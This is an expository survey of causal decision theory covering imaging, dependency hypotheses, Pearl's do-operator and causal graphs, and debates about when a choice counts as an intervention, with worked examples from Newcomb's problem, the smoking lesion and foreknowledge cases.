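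Howard Sobel and James Joyce put the causal information into the probabilities, so that the formula works with any partition. They did this with *imaging*, an operation that Lewis had described in 1976. Conditioning on A discards the worlds where A is false and scales up the rest in proportion. Imaging on A moves the probability of each world to the closest world where A is true, and leaves it in place if A is already true. If several worlds are equally close, or if A would set off a chancy process, imaging can divide the probability among them. In symbols, Wᴬ(C) is the share of W's probability that moves to worlds where C is true, and the imaged probability of C is:

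Pᴬ(C) = Σ P(W) × Wᴬ(C)

The sum runs over all worlds W. Here is what happens to the agent's credences in Newcomb's problem when she supposes that she takes one box.

| World | Credence | After conditioning | After imaging, box's contents kept | After imaging, predictor's accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxes, box full | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| One-boxes, box empty | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
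| Two-boxes, box full | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-boxes, box empty | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the closest one-boxing world has the same contents in the box, the 0.495 in the last row moves to "one-boxes, box empty", and the 0.005 above it moves to "one-boxes, box full". The probability that the box is full is then 0.495 + 0.005 = 0.5. If the predictor is instead right or wrong as before in the closest world, the 0.495 moves to "one-boxes, box full", and the probability that the box is full is 0.495 + 0.495 = 0.99.

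Under imaging on two-boxing, the probability that the opaque box is full is 0.5 if the closest worlds hold the box's contents fixed and 0.01 if they hold the predictor's accuracy fixed. The choice between two-boxing and one-boxing therefore depends on the closeness relation, as it depended on the similarity ordering for Gibbard and Harper, so replacing conditioning with imaging does not by itself make a decision theory causal.

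### A formula that works with any states

With the imaged probabilities in hand, Sobel and Joyce can average over individual worlds:

EU(A) = Σ Pᴬ(W) × U(W)

Joyce also proved that one can group the worlds into any states Z₁, Z₂ and so on without changing the result:

EU(A) = Σᵢ Pᴬ(Zᵢ) × Uᴬ(Zᵢ)

Here Uᴬ(Zᵢ) is the average utility of the worlds in Zᵢ, again weighted by the imaged probabilities. A world W in Zᵢ contributes Pᴬ(Zᵢ) × Pᴬ(W | Zᵢ) × U(W) to the total. The first two factors multiply to Pᴬ(W), so W contributes the same amount whichever state it belongs to.

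With imaging, the agent can use the states "prediction right" and "prediction wrong" without getting the wrong answer. If the closest worlds have the same box contents, each state has a probability of 0.5 under either supposition, and the expected payoff of two-boxing is $1,000 higher. The agent no longer has to find the right partition, but she still has to know what she influences in order to image correctly.

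In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow works out what each act would achieve in each world and then averages over the agent's actual credences, instead of moving her credences first. Two-boxing would bring her $1,001,000 in both worlds where the box is full and $1,000 in both where it is empty, always $1,000 more than one-boxing would. The two methods always give the same total, but Gallow's shows more clearly that CDT values an act by what it would accomplish.

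### When the versions agree

Lewis believed that causal decision theorists "differ mainly in matters of emphasis and formulation". Armendt counted four versions of the theory and agreed that they were alike in spirit, but thought their differences were philosophically significant. Gallow collects the proofs that the versions agree and states what each proof assumes.

Lewis's formula matches Gibbard and Harper's if there is always a fact about which outcome each act would have, if an outcome consists of an act together with a state, and if it settles everything the agent cares about. Under these assumptions:

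1. Each dependency hypothesis lists, for every act, the state that would result.
2. The hypotheses are mutually exclusive, so P(A > S) is the sum of the credences in those that list S for A.
3. Given A and one of these hypotheses, S has a probability of 1 if the hypothesis lists it for A, and 0 otherwise.
4. Grouping the terms by state gives Gibbard and Harper's formula, and grouping them by hypothesis gives Lewis's.

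Skyrms's K's may specify more than Lewis's, such as what the predictor had for breakfast. The extra detail doesn't change an act's expected utility if a K from either partition, together with the act, fixes the chances of every outcome, and if the agent's credences given that K and act equal those chances. When a K is divided more finely, the act then has the same value in each part as in the whole, and the weights of the parts add up to the weight of the whole.

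Rabinowicz (2009), in *Letters from Long Ago*, shows that Lewis's formula is a kind of imaging. It spreads the probability of a world over the worlds where the agent does A and the same dependency hypothesis holds, in proportion to her credence in them. For example, if a world where she has the lesion and abstains is imaged on her smoking, 21% of its probability moves to worlds where she has the lesion, smokes and gets cancer, and 79% to worlds where she has the lesion, smokes and stays well. Sobel spreads the probability according to the chances that A would produce each result. The two formulas therefore agree if the agent's credences, given A and the dependency hypothesis, equal those chances.

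Joyce doubted that there is always a definite chance to use. For example, he thought the actual facts do not determine what chance an additional child, one you never actually have, would have of becoming a dentist. He therefore required only that the imaged probability lie between two bounds. Suppose you are 80% confident that the chance of some result would be one half, and 20% confident that it would have no definite chance. The result's imaged probability must then be at least 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. It must also be at most 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, because the same calculation gives the result's not occurring a probability of at least 0.4. Lewis had misgivings about such cases too, but he put off choosing between his approach and Sobel's until a case forced him to.

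### News from the future

Lewis and Sobel disagree about cases in which the agent has reliable information about how a chancy process will turn out. Lewis described such a case in a 1982 letter to Rabinowicz. You are about to go into battle. Spending all you have on armour would greatly improve your chances of surviving but leave you penniless. You also have excellent reason to trust news from the future that you will survive, but the news does not include whether you bought the armour.

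Suppose, for illustration, that armour raises the chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.9, and that surviving with your money is worth 10, surviving as a pauper 6 and dying 0. Sobel's chances give 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 for buying armour and 0.5 × 10 = 5 for not buying it. Lewis's formula uses your credences, which now make survival certain, so it gives 6 for buying armour and 10 for keeping your money. Rabinowicz argued that the two theories conflict here, but conceded that Lewis's was not meant to guide choice in such cases. Lewis had excluded them from his theory, and wrote to Rabinowicz that he had no idea which choice was rational.

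According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the versions of CDT make the same recommendations in cases that meet their background assumptions, and Adam Bales's 2016 article *The Pauper's Problem* compares them in special cases that do not.

Gallow has a simpler example, in which the act does not affect the foreseen event. You can pay $50 for a bet that returns $150 if a fair coin lands heads, so you gain $100 on heads and lose $50 on tails. A reliable oracle has told you that the coin will land tails. The value of betting depends on how you image.

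| Rule for supposing that you bet | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Heads and tails each get half the probability of every world | +$25 |
| The same, except that worlds where you do bet stay as they are | $25 − $75 × your credence that you will bet |
| The coin lands as it actually does | −$50 |

The top rule recommends taking a bet that you know you will lose. The middle rule adds *strong centering*, the principle that if you actually do A, supposing A changes nothing. This rule recommends refusing if your credence that you will bet is above one third, and accepting if it is below. If you followed this advice and noticed that you were about to refuse, you would then have a reason to bet. Only the bottom rule always recommends refusing, because it holds fixed whatever the act does not influence, including future events. Gallow concludes that foreknowledge is a problem for some imaging rules and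 not for CDT itself. This conclusion is convincing for the coin case, but the pauper's problem is harder because the armour does influence survival.

Rabinowicz had argued for much the same treatment of independent coins in his 1982 reply to Lewis. Sobel had suggested using the actual outcome if the agent performs the act and the ordinary chance if she does not, which amounts to the middle rule. Rabinowicz objected that when an agent declines a bet on heads and the coin lands heads, she would have won if she had taken the bet.

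He also gave an example in which you win a bet if two coins match. The first has a 1/2 chance of heads and lands heads whatever you do. The second has a 1/3 chance of heads, and someone will toss it only if you bet. The ordinary chance of winning is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/2. But if you declined and the first coin landed heads, the right figure for your chance of winning if you had bet is 1/3, rather than the ordinary chance or certainty, because only the second coin's result was undetermined.

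Strong centering also conflicts with Lewis's attempt to identify his dependency hypotheses with sets of worlds that have the same chances. For any world v, Lewis needs a world u that has the same chances and in which the agent does A. By strong centering, A would certainly lead to u if she were in u. Since v has the same chances, A would certainly lead to u from v as well, so the outcome of A would never be a matter of chance. Lewis answered that his chances do not obey strong centering. If a fair coin is going to land heads, then it would land heads if someone tossed it, but the chance of heads is still one half.

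Listwa (2018), in *The faulty signal problem*, continues the comparison of Lewis and Sobel with a case of backward causation, and favours Sobel.

The order in which an agent images and conditions on evidence can also matter. In another of Gallow's cases, Santa has given either you or your sister a toy, and the other coal. You must put a decorative sticker on one of the wrapped gifts, and an oracle says that the gift you choose contains the toy. If you first condition on the oracle's news and then suppose that you put the sticker on your own gift or on your sister's, your probability of getting the toy is 0.5 either way, so you should be indifferent.

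Christopher Hitchcock reverses the order, imaging on the act first and then conditioning on the news. The probability that you get the toy is then 1 if you put the sticker on your own gift and 0 if you put it on your sister's. Gallow objects that the sticker cannot change what is in the wrapping. If you could see inside both gifts and watched your sister pay $90 to put the sticker on hers, you would think she was wasting her money.

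### Joyce's representation theorem

If CDT and EDT differ only in how an agent supposes an act, perhaps one way of supposing is incoherent. One might look for such a result in a *representation theorem*, which shows that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, such as transitivity, then some pair of probability and utility functions yields expected utilities that match those preferences. Armendt proved a representation theorem for CDT in 1986, and argued that it put the theory on an equal footing with rivals that already had one.

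Joyce proved a more general theorem in 1999. It covers preferences under suppositions, such as preferring X on the supposition that A is true to Y on the supposition that B is true. The value of X on the supposition of A is:

Uᴬ(X) = Σ Pᴬ(W | X) × U(W)

The expected utility of an act is its value on the supposition that the agent does it, Uᴬ(A). The formula gives EDT if Pᴬ(W) = P(W | A), and CDT if Pᴬ comes from a causal form of imaging. Both make A certain on the supposition of A, and both can produce preferences that satisfy the axioms, because the axioms constrain how preferences fit together and place no conditions on what influences what. An agent who gives the box a 0.99 probability of being full when she supposes that she one-boxes can therefore be as coherent as one who gives it 0.5.

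The theorem does not specify which kind of supposition to use, so Joyce had to defend the causal kind separately. He argued that evaluating an act means asking what would happen if one did it. Defenders of EDT can accept the theorem and reject that claim.

### Taking causation as given

All these accounts use the notion of influence without defining it. Skyrms refers to factors outside the agent's influence, and Lewis to what depends causally on her acts. Joyce and Sobel need a closeness relation that holds the right things fixed. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* counts it as an advantage of EDT that it needs only probabilistic independence, which has an exact definition: A and S are independent if P(S | A) = P(S). Cause has no agreed definition, and Bertrand Russell wanted to banish the word from philosophy.

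Causal decision theorists reply that they can borrow the concept of causation from metaphysics. Joyce allowed for several ways of understanding it, including probabilistic theories of causation, conditional chances and counterfactual dependence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of CDT also reject the positivist demand to define causation in terms of what we can observe, but try to clarify it enough to use it safely.

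The reply is reasonable up to a point. Someone deciding whether to smoke doesn't need a theory of causation to understand the difference between a habit that causes cancer and one that merely accompanies it. But a decision theory that borrows the concept of causation without analyzing it gives definite advice only where that concept is definite, and the coin and photon examples show that the advice can depend heavily on exactly what an agent holds fixed.

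A dependency hypothesis states how everything the agent cares about depends on her acts, but Lewis's formula also doesn't show how she could build one from smaller causal claims or test it against data. To tell whether a lesion or a habit causes cancer when the cancer rates fit both explanations, she needs to represent the separate causal links and know what evidence would bear on each.

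## Causal graphs and structural equations, from 1993

Statisticians and economists face the same need when they try to predict a new policy's effects from data collected before anyone has tried it. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, in *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993), drew causal claims as a graph and represented a policy as a change to the graph. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, did the same with systems of equations and credited the idea of deleting an equation to a 1960 paper by the economists Strotz and Wold.

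### Variables, arrows and the Markov condition

A *variable* has two or more possible values, such as "smokes" and "abstains". A *causal graph* is a set of variables joined by arrows from direct cause to effect, with no cycles. The *parents* of a variable X are the variables with arrows into X, and its *descendants* are the variables you can reach from X by following arrows.

Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables are in the graph. If the graph contains only the striking of a match and the match catching fire, the striking is a direct cause of the fire. If we add the heating of the sulphur on the tip, the striking causes the fire indirectly, by causing the heating.

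The graph for the smoking case has an arrow from the lesion to smoking and another from the lesion to cancer. Its strongest assumption is that there is no arrow from smoking to cancer. Pearl stresses that leaving out an arrow rules out an influence, whereas including one only allows for an influence, which may be weak.

The *causal Markov condition* connects the graph to probabilities. Given the values of its parents, each variable is independent of all the others except its descendants. Spirtes and colleagues illustrate this with a child who catches chicken pox. Once we know she is infected, learning whether she caught the virus at daycare or at a playgroup doesn't change her chance of a rash. Likewise, 21% of people with the lesion get cancer whether or not they smoke, so once we know someone has the lesion, smoking is no further evidence of cancer.

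The condition lets us write the probability of any combination of values as a product with one factor for each variable:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Πᵢ P(xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ)

With L for the lesion, S for smoking and C for cancer, this becomes P(L, S, C) = P(L) × P(S | L) × P(C | L). The probability of having the lesion, smoking and getting cancer is 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.21 = 0.09975. The probability of smoking and getting cancer without the lesion is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00025. The two add up to 0.10, the agent's credence that she smokes and gets cancer.

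A graph usually implies more independencies than you can see by applying the condition to one variable at a time. Pearl devised a test, *d-separation*, that finds all of them by tracing the paths between two variables, whichever way the arrows point, and checking whether each path is blocked. Learning the value of a common cause, or of a middle link in a chain, blocks a path, while learning the value of a common effect opens one. For example, two coin tosses are independent, but they become dependent once you learn that at least one landed tails.

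### The do-operator

Pearl writes do(A=a) for an *intervention* that sets the variable A to the value a from outside. It removes the arrows into A and leaves every other causal relation intact. To find the new probabilities, we take the product above and drop the factor for A, which gives the *truncated factorisation*:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | do(A=a)) = Π P(xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ), over every Xᵢ except A

This holds for combinations in which A has the value a. All others get probability zero.

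Conditioning on A = a divides each remaining probability by the same number, P(a), while intervening to set A = a divides each one by P(a | parents of A), which can vary with the parents' values.

| | Credence | Conditioning on smoking | do(smoking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion, smokes | 0.475 | 0.475 / 0.5 = 0.95 | 0.475 / 0.95 = 0.5 |
| No lesion, smokes | 0.025 | 0.025 / 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.025 / 0.05 = 0.5 |
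| Lesion, abstains | 0.025 | 0 | 0 |
| No lesion, abstains | 0.475 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of cancer is therefore 0.95 × 0.21 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.20 after conditioning and 0.5 × 0.21 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.11 after intervening. For abstaining, it is 0.02 after conditioning and 0.11 after intervening. As Yudkowsky notes, an intervention can change only the probabilities of variables downstream of the act.

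Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, puts these probabilities into the expected utility formula:

EU(a) = Σ P(y | do(A=a)) × U(y)

The sum is over outcomes y. If an outcome includes the act, smoking is worth −1 and abstaining is worth −11, as before. Pearl adds that an agent who used conditional probabilities would tamper with a barometer to prevent a storm.

For Newcomb's problem, we can draw arrows from a predisposition to the act and to the prediction, and from those two to the payoff. Suppose that half of all people are predisposed to take one box, that the predictor always detects this, and that 1% of people act against their predisposition. Conditioning on one-boxing raises the probability of the one-boxing predisposition from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.99 / 0.5 = 0.99, so the box is full with probability 0.99. Under either do(one-box) or do(two-box), the predisposition keeps its probability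 of 0.5, so the box is full with probability 0.5. One-boxing then has an expected payoff of 500,000 and two-boxing 501,000. The box's probabilities of being full and the expected payoffs are the same if people always follow their predispositions and the predictor misreads 1% of them instead.

*Intervention*, a textbook chapter on causal models, draws nearly the same graph, with the agent's character as the common cause. It suggests that Newcomb's problem may not be a legitimate decision problem, because the states in a decision table should be independent of the acts. But CDT requires the states to be independent of the acts only once the agent has intervened, not in her credences, and Newcomb's problem meets that requirement.

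The calculation for cancer also resembles Skyrms's K-expectation. If the graph includes all the act's parents, the truncated factorisation gives

P(y | do(A=a)) = Σₖ P(k) × P(y | a, k)

where k runs over the combinations of values those parents can have. Skyrms asked for a full specification of everything outside the agent's influence. With a graph, the direct causes of her act are enough.

### Structural equations and counterfactuals

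The do-operator uses only a graph and conditional probabilities, so it does not require a fact about how an untossed coin would have landed. A *structural causal model* contains more. It has an equation for each variable that fixes its value from its parents and a background factor, Uᵢ:

Xᵢ = fᵢ(parents of Xᵢ, Uᵢ)

All the uncertainty is in the background factors. If these are independent of one another and the graph has no cycles, the causal Markov condition follows as a theorem. To intervene on A, we replace its equation with A = a, which gives the same probabilities as the truncated factorisation.

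The equals sign in these equations has a direction. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, gives an equation in which the severity of a disease determines the severity of a symptom. We can solve it algebraically for the disease's severity, but relieving the symptom does not cure the disease.

With equations we can also work out what would have happened in a particular case, given what did happen. *Intervention* has a convenient example. On some days you have a potassium deficiency (D = 1), which causes spots in your vision (V) and a craving that makes you eat a banana (A). Spots lead to a headache (H) later in the day unless you eat the banana:

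- V = D
- A = D
- H = V × (1 − A)

One morning you eat a banana, and no headache follows. Would you have had one without the banana?

1. Infer the background factors from what happened. You ate a banana, so D = 1.
2. Replace the equation for the act. A = D becomes A = 0.
3. Recompute the rest. V = 1, so H = 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, and you would have had a headache.

Suppose you have the deficiency on 20% of days. The probability of a headache given that you eat no banana is 0, because those are the days without a deficiency. The probability under do(no banana) is 0.2. For the morning when you ate a banana, the probability that you would have had a headache without it is 1.

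The third number can depend on details that no experiment reveals. Suppose half the patients in a trial die with the drug and half die without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may kill the half who would have lived without it and save the other half. Both models give a probability of death of 0.5 under either intervention, but only in the second would a patient who took the drug and died have lived without it. As Pearl observes, nobody can test the same death twice, with and without treatment.

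Someone deciding whether to take the drug can ignore the difference, since her chance of dying is 0.5 either way. In general, an agent making a decision about the future needs only to condition on what she knows about things her act will not affect, and then apply the do-operator. The exception is an agent who has information about an effect of her act, like the soldier in the pauper's problem who trusts a report that he will survive. Surviving with his money was worth 10 there, and surviving as a pauper was worth 6.

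Suppose armour never kills anyone. Then the earlier chances of survival, 0.5 without armour and 0.9 with it, mean that 50% of soldiers would survive either way, 40% would survive only with armour, and 10% would die either way. The news rules out the last group. If you had thought yourself equally likely to buy armour or not, the probability that you would survive without it is now 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.71, so keeping your money is worth 7.1 and buying armour 6. If you had been 90% sure of buying, keeping your money would be worth only 5.8. The three steps support Lewis's formula in the first case and Sobel's in the second, so the advice depends on what you had expected to do, which is awkward.

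### Graphs that fit the same data

The overall rates in the smoking case fit the graph with the lesion, but they also fit a graph in which smoking causes cancer and one in which cancer causes smoking.

| Graph | Probability of smoking and getting cancer | Cancer under do(smoke) | Cancer under do(abstain) | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking → cancer | 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 | 20% | 2% | Abstain |
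| Cancer → smoking | 0.11 × 0.909 = 0.10 | 11% | 11% | Smoke |
| Smoking ← lesion → cancer | 0.475 × 0.21 + 0.025 × 0.01 = 0.10 | 11% | 11% | Smoke |

The middle graph would be right if an early tumour caused a craving for nicotine. With two variables, an arrow in either direction can fit any data, because P(S) × P(C | S) and P(C) × P(S | C) both equal P(S & C). An experiment that made people smoke would distinguish the top graph from the other two, but not those two from each other.

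Measuring a third variable can sometimes replace an experiment. In an example from Pearl's 1995 paper, investigators cannot observe the gene that may cause both smoking and cancer, but they can measure tar in people's lungs. We can apply this example to the numbers in the smoking case by assuming that 95% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers have tar deposits, then comparing two sets of cancer rates.

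| | Smokers with tar | Smokers without tar | Non-smokers with tar | Non-smokers without tar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lesion does all the harm | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| Tar does all the harm | 21% | 1% | 21% | 1% |

Both rows average out at 20% for smokers and 2% for non-smokers. Assume that smoking could cause cancer only by way of tar, and that the lesion affects tar only by making people smoke. Pearl proves that the effect of smoking is then

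P(c | do(s)) = Σₜ P(t | s) × Σₛ′ P(c | s′, t) × P(s′)

where t is the presence or absence of tar and s′ runs over smoking and abstaining. If the data match the top row, the inner sum is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11% with or without tar, so smoking leaves the risk at 11%. If they match the bottom row, smoking gives 0.95 × 21% + 0.05 × 1% = 20%. The agent can learn whether smoking is dangerous without observing the lesion or making anyone smoke. She still has to trust the two assumptions about tar, and in Pearl's view every causal conclusion from observation depends on some assumption that observation cannot test.

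Spirtes and colleagues also designed procedures that search for graphs that fit a set of data. Many of these assume *faithfulness*, which means that the data contain no independencies beyond those that the Markov condition implies. The assumption fails when influences cancel exactly, as they do in the banana example. You never get a headache, so your records would show no connection between headaches and bananas. If you relied on faithfulness, you would conclude that bananas have no effect on headaches, and might stop eating them.

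### Graphs compared with closeness of worlds

Pearl claims several advantages over Lewis's account. People could not store all the possible worlds in their heads, let alone find the closest, and they may disagree about how similar two worlds are. A graph is much smaller. Twenty yes-or-no variables have 1,048,576 combinations of values, but if none has more than three parents, the agent needs to store at most 20 × 8 = 160 probabilities.

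Graphs also avoid the problem of Elga's egg. Stern's *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs* (2016) describes how later authors gave up Lewis's ambition to explain causation by counterfactuals and let the causal facts determine what to hold fixed. An arrow already points from the cracking of the egg to the cooked egg, so nobody has to derive its direction from the size of miracles. Later authors took up the separate question of whether the resulting counterfactuals obey Lewis's or Stalnaker's logic.

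Pearl goes too far in concluding that research on causal inference has "settled this debate" about which probabilities an agent should use. Once the agent has a graph, the calculation is mechanical, but two people can draw different graphs, just as they can rank worlds differently. People who disagree about graphs are better off than people who disagree about rankings, because they can find the arrow in dispute and often collect data that bear on it.

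They also have to choose the variables well. Spirtes and colleagues admit that, strictly speaking, nearly every variable would count as a cause of nearly every other, since a dictator could make the number of births in Chicago depend on the price of tea in China. In practice we consider only a limited range of circumstances. Variables can also be too coarse. Suppose a cue ball may hit either or both of two other balls. Even if we know there was "a collision", learning that one ball dropped into its pocket is still evidence about what happened to the other. Knowing the cue ball's exact momentum would make the two outcomes independent.

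The variables must also include every common cause of any two of them, unless that cause has the same value for everyone, a condition Spirtes and colleagues call *causal sufficiency*. An agent who had never heard of the lesion might draw an arrow from smoking to cancer, estimate the risks at 20% and 2%, and abstain needlessly. Some pairs of particles in quantum experiments seem to violate the Markov condition even when no common cause has been left out. Spirtes and colleagues reply that we still use classical physics to compute orbits even though it is literally false, and that no one has found a convincing counterexample among everyday objects.

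The credences that CDT uses can violate the condition for another reason. If you are unsure whether a coin is biased, seeing it land heads raises your credence that the next toss will land heads, although neither toss affects the other. Spirtes and colleagues therefore apply the condition to credences only conditional on a particular graph and particular strengths of influence.

Finally, an intervention must be able to change one mechanism without disturbing the rest. A car's motor usually turns the wheels, but when the car rolls downhill the wheels can turn the motor, and no single graph represents both cases. Spirtes and colleagues also describe a study that found higher death rates in smaller cars. Others used it to argue that making American cars smaller would cause more deaths. But the danger of riding in a small car depends on the size of the other cars on the road, which the policy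 would also change. Using the graph for Newcomb's problem assumes that something could make the agent take one box without affecting how the predictor reads her predisposition.

### Hard and soft interventions

The do-operator represents a *hard* intervention, which removes the influence of all a variable's usual causes. A *soft* intervention changes how the variable responds to those causes but leaves their arrows in place. Eberhardt and Scheines analyse both kinds in *Interventions and Causal Inference* and point out that assigning people's behaviour at random is sometimes impossible or unethical. In *Weak Interventions and Instrumental Variables*, Eberhardt traces the preference for hard interventions to the statistician R. A. Fisher. Randomizing a treatment makes it independent even of causes that nobody has thought of.

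Spirtes and colleagues compare a completely effective ban on smoking with a cigarette tax. Income still affects who smokes under the tax, but not under the ban. To calculate the effect of a soft intervention such as the tax, we replace the factor for the variable instead of dropping it.

In the smoking case, suppose a tax cuts smoking by 40% both among people with the lesion and among people without it. Now 57% of the first group and 3% of the second smoke, which is 30% of the population. The cancer rate among smokers is still 20%, because 95% of them still have the lesion. Among non-smokers it rises from 2% to about 7%, because more people with the lesion now abstain. The overall rate remains 11%. If a lottery decided who smoked, the rate would be 11% among both smokers and non-smokers.

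When CDT uses do(smoke), it treats the agent's choice like the lottery, not like the tax. The definition of an intervention does not guarantee this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an intervention is a causal process that comes from outside the system in the right way, and it has no essential connection with human action. An ordinary choice has causes, perhaps including a lesion or a predisposition. In 1994, Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour asked when such a choice counts as an intervention.

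## Whether a choice is an intervention, from 1994

Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening*, proposed that EDT and CDT can share the rule of maximizing expected utility using ordinary conditional probabilities. In their view, the two sides disagree about whether the agent should condition on the act itself, such as smoking, or on an intervention that brings the act about. In a passage Stern quotes, they write that the difference "does not turn on any difference in normative principles" but concerns the causes of a choice.

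### One rule, two events

To apply the proposal to the smoking case, we add a variable I for the intervention:

I → smoking ← lesion → cancer

The intervention variable I can make the agent smoke, make her abstain, or be "off", in which case the usual causes determine whether she smokes. The 20% and 2% cancer rates describe people for whom I is off. Nothing in the graph causes I, and the only path from I to the lesion passes through smoking, which is an effect of both. By the causal Markov condition, I and the lesion are therefore independent.

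The formula gives EDT's values for the two acts if the agent conditions on smoking or abstaining, and CDT's values if she conditions on an intervention that makes her smoke or abstain. In *Intervening is Conditioning*, Huber defends the general thesis that probabilities after an intervention are conditional probabilities of a certain kind.

On this proposal, what an agent should do depends on what she believes about the causes of her choice. She should abstain if she believes that the lesion affects her choice as it affects everyone else's smoking, and smoke if she believes that her deliberation overrides the lesion's influence. Glymour and Meek did not say that either belief is always correct.

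In Newcomb's problem, the second belief is hard to maintain. If every player's choice were an intervention, the choices would be independent of the forecasts. A predictor who forecast one-boxing for half the players would then be right only half the time. A 99% record with people who deliberated much as the agent does is therefore strong evidence that such choices are not interventions. Stern adds that if the predictor's success rate applies to this particular agent's choice, rather than to players in general, the problem's description already rules out an intervention. On Glymour and Meek's proposal, she should then take one box.

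Two-boxers can reject this conclusion because their argument does not depend on choices being free of outside causes. Lewis's agent can be certain that a predisposition caused both her choice and the forecast. She still weights the possible contents of the box by her present credences, so she takes both boxes. An evidentialist and a causalist can therefore agree on every arrow in the graph and still disagree about a principle, namely which weights to use.

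In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz finds three problems with Glymour and Meek's proposal and suggests that fixing them leads back to roughly the theory of Lewis and Skyrms.

### Agents who may not be intervening

In the chapter "Decision and Intervention", Stern accepts Glymour and Meek's framework and asks when an agent should regard herself as intervening. Her intention must be a cause of her act and independent of the act's other causes.

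Moriah, for example, wants yellowish skin for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, but it doesn't influence her plan to dye her skin. She is intervening, so dyeing her skin gives her no reason to expect fatigue.

If a predictor is perfect, the agent's choice cannot be an intervention. Stern imagines a predictor that is right in every possible case, not just in every trial so far. Any cause of the agent's act that was independent of the forecast would sometimes make this predictor wrong, so no such cause can exist. Stern concludes that the agent should follow EDT and take one box, which yields $1,000,000 instead of $1,000.

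An imperfect predictor can also rule out interventions. Suppose that a predictor is right 95% of the time and that its errors are pure chance, with no cause that anyone could exploit. Under EDT, one-boxing is then worth 950,000 and two-boxing 51,000, and Stern again favours one-boxing. He says the same about a predictor whose errors are caused only by heavy fluctuations in air pressure, which the agent cannot control.

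Pearl holds that agents should treat every genuine decision as an intervention. J. L. Mackie argued that someone who faces a perfect predictor has no real choice to make. Stern replies with Michael Dummett's argument that the agent still has possibilities to rule out, because she does not yet know what she will do and knows that she will do whatever she decides. This is a good reason to think that she has a decision to make, but a two-boxer can agree and still hold the forecast fixed when deciding.

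Often an agent will be unsure whether she is intervening. She might then average the values that CDT and EDT give each act, weighting CDT's by her credence that she is intervening. If this credence is 0.5, the results for the two running examples are:

- One-boxing: 0.5 × 500,000 + 0.5 × 990,000 = 745,000
- Two-boxing: 0.5 × 501,000 + 0.5 × 11,000 = 256,000
- Smoking: 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−10) = −5.5
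- Abstaining: 0.5 × (−11) + 0.5 × (−2) = −6.5

She should take one box, but she should also smoke. Two-boxing is better only if her credence that she is intervening is above 979/980, whereas smoking is better at any credence above 4/9.

Stern rejects this average because it ignores *how* an agent might fail to intervene. Suppose that an obsession with Halloween makes children dye their skin and also gets them ostracized at school. Moriah does not know whether she is obsessed. An obsession might have caused her plan to use the dye, but an iron deficiency could not have. If she conditions on having yellowish skin, even with a reduced weight, she will count the dye as evidence of both an obsession and an iron deficiency.

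His solution is to condition on the intention instead of the act:

EU(x) = Σ P(K) × V(intending to x, K)

Each K is a hypothesis about the causal graph and the chances that go with it, and V is the value of forming the intention if K is true. Stern had earlier proposed a similar rule, with do(x) in place of the intention, for agents unsure which graph is right. Under the new rule, Moriah's intention is evidence of ostracism on the hypotheses where an obsession may have caused it, but it is not evidence of fatigue on any hypothesis she takes seriously.

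In the smoking case, the new rule gives the same figures as the average, so it tells the agent to abstain unless her credence that the lesion does not influence her intention is above 4/9. Stern admits that this conflicts with a near-consensus that she should smoke. He replies that if the lesion does influence her intention, choosing to smoke raises the objective probability of cancer. A causal decision theorist will object that the choice only reveals a risk that already existed, so Stern's reply assumes what the two sides dispute.

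A case from Andy Egan's 2007 paper gives Stern better support. An agent can press a button that will kill all psychopaths, and she believes that only a psychopath would press it. Suppose a world without psychopaths is worth 10 to her, her own death −100, and doing nothing 0. Her credence that she is a psychopath is 0.05.

With do(press), pressing is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 4.5, so she should press. Stern's rule values pressing at −100, because someone who believes that only psychopaths press cannot think she might be an exception. Stern reports that most philosophers think she should not press, although Arif Ahmed argues that this intuition is mistaken.

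A causal decision theorist can try to explain the intuition without giving up do(press). As the agent becomes inclined to press, she gets evidence that she is a psychopath, and she should update her credence before she recalculates. Once that credence exceeds 1/11, pressing is worth less than doing nothing. This reply works only if she notices the inclination before she presses.

### Crystal balls and time travellers

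Hitchcock, in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2016), returned to Glymour and Meek's proposal and extended it to exotic cases, involving crystal balls or time travellers, in which agents have evidence about the effects of what they are about to do. Gallow calls a belief *foreknowledge* if it is at least partly about the future and was caused by the future events it concerns.

Suppose, in the spirit of another of Egan's examples, that you can travel back in time and try to prevent the fire that destroyed the library of Alexandria. You know that the library burned. It would have survived only if you had tried to save it and no hidden obstacle had stopped you:

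trying → fate of the library ← obstacle

Saving the library adds 10 units of utility and trying subtracts 1. Before you consider the historical evidence, you have a credence of 0.5 that you will try and 0.5 that there is an obstacle, and you treat the two as independent. The value of trying depends on whether you condition on the fire before or after you suppose the intervention.

| Order | Probability of an obstacle, supposing you try | Value of trying |
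|---|---|---|
| Condition on the fire, then intervene | 2/3 | 1/3 × 10 − 1 = 2.33 |
| Intervene, then condition on the fire | 1 | 0 × 10 − 1 = −1 |

In the top row, the fire rules out only the combination in which you try and meet no obstacle. The other three combinations are equally likely, and two of them include an obstacle. Staying at home is worth 0, so the trip comes out better under this order even though you know the library burned. Staying at home comes out better in the bottom row, which seems right.

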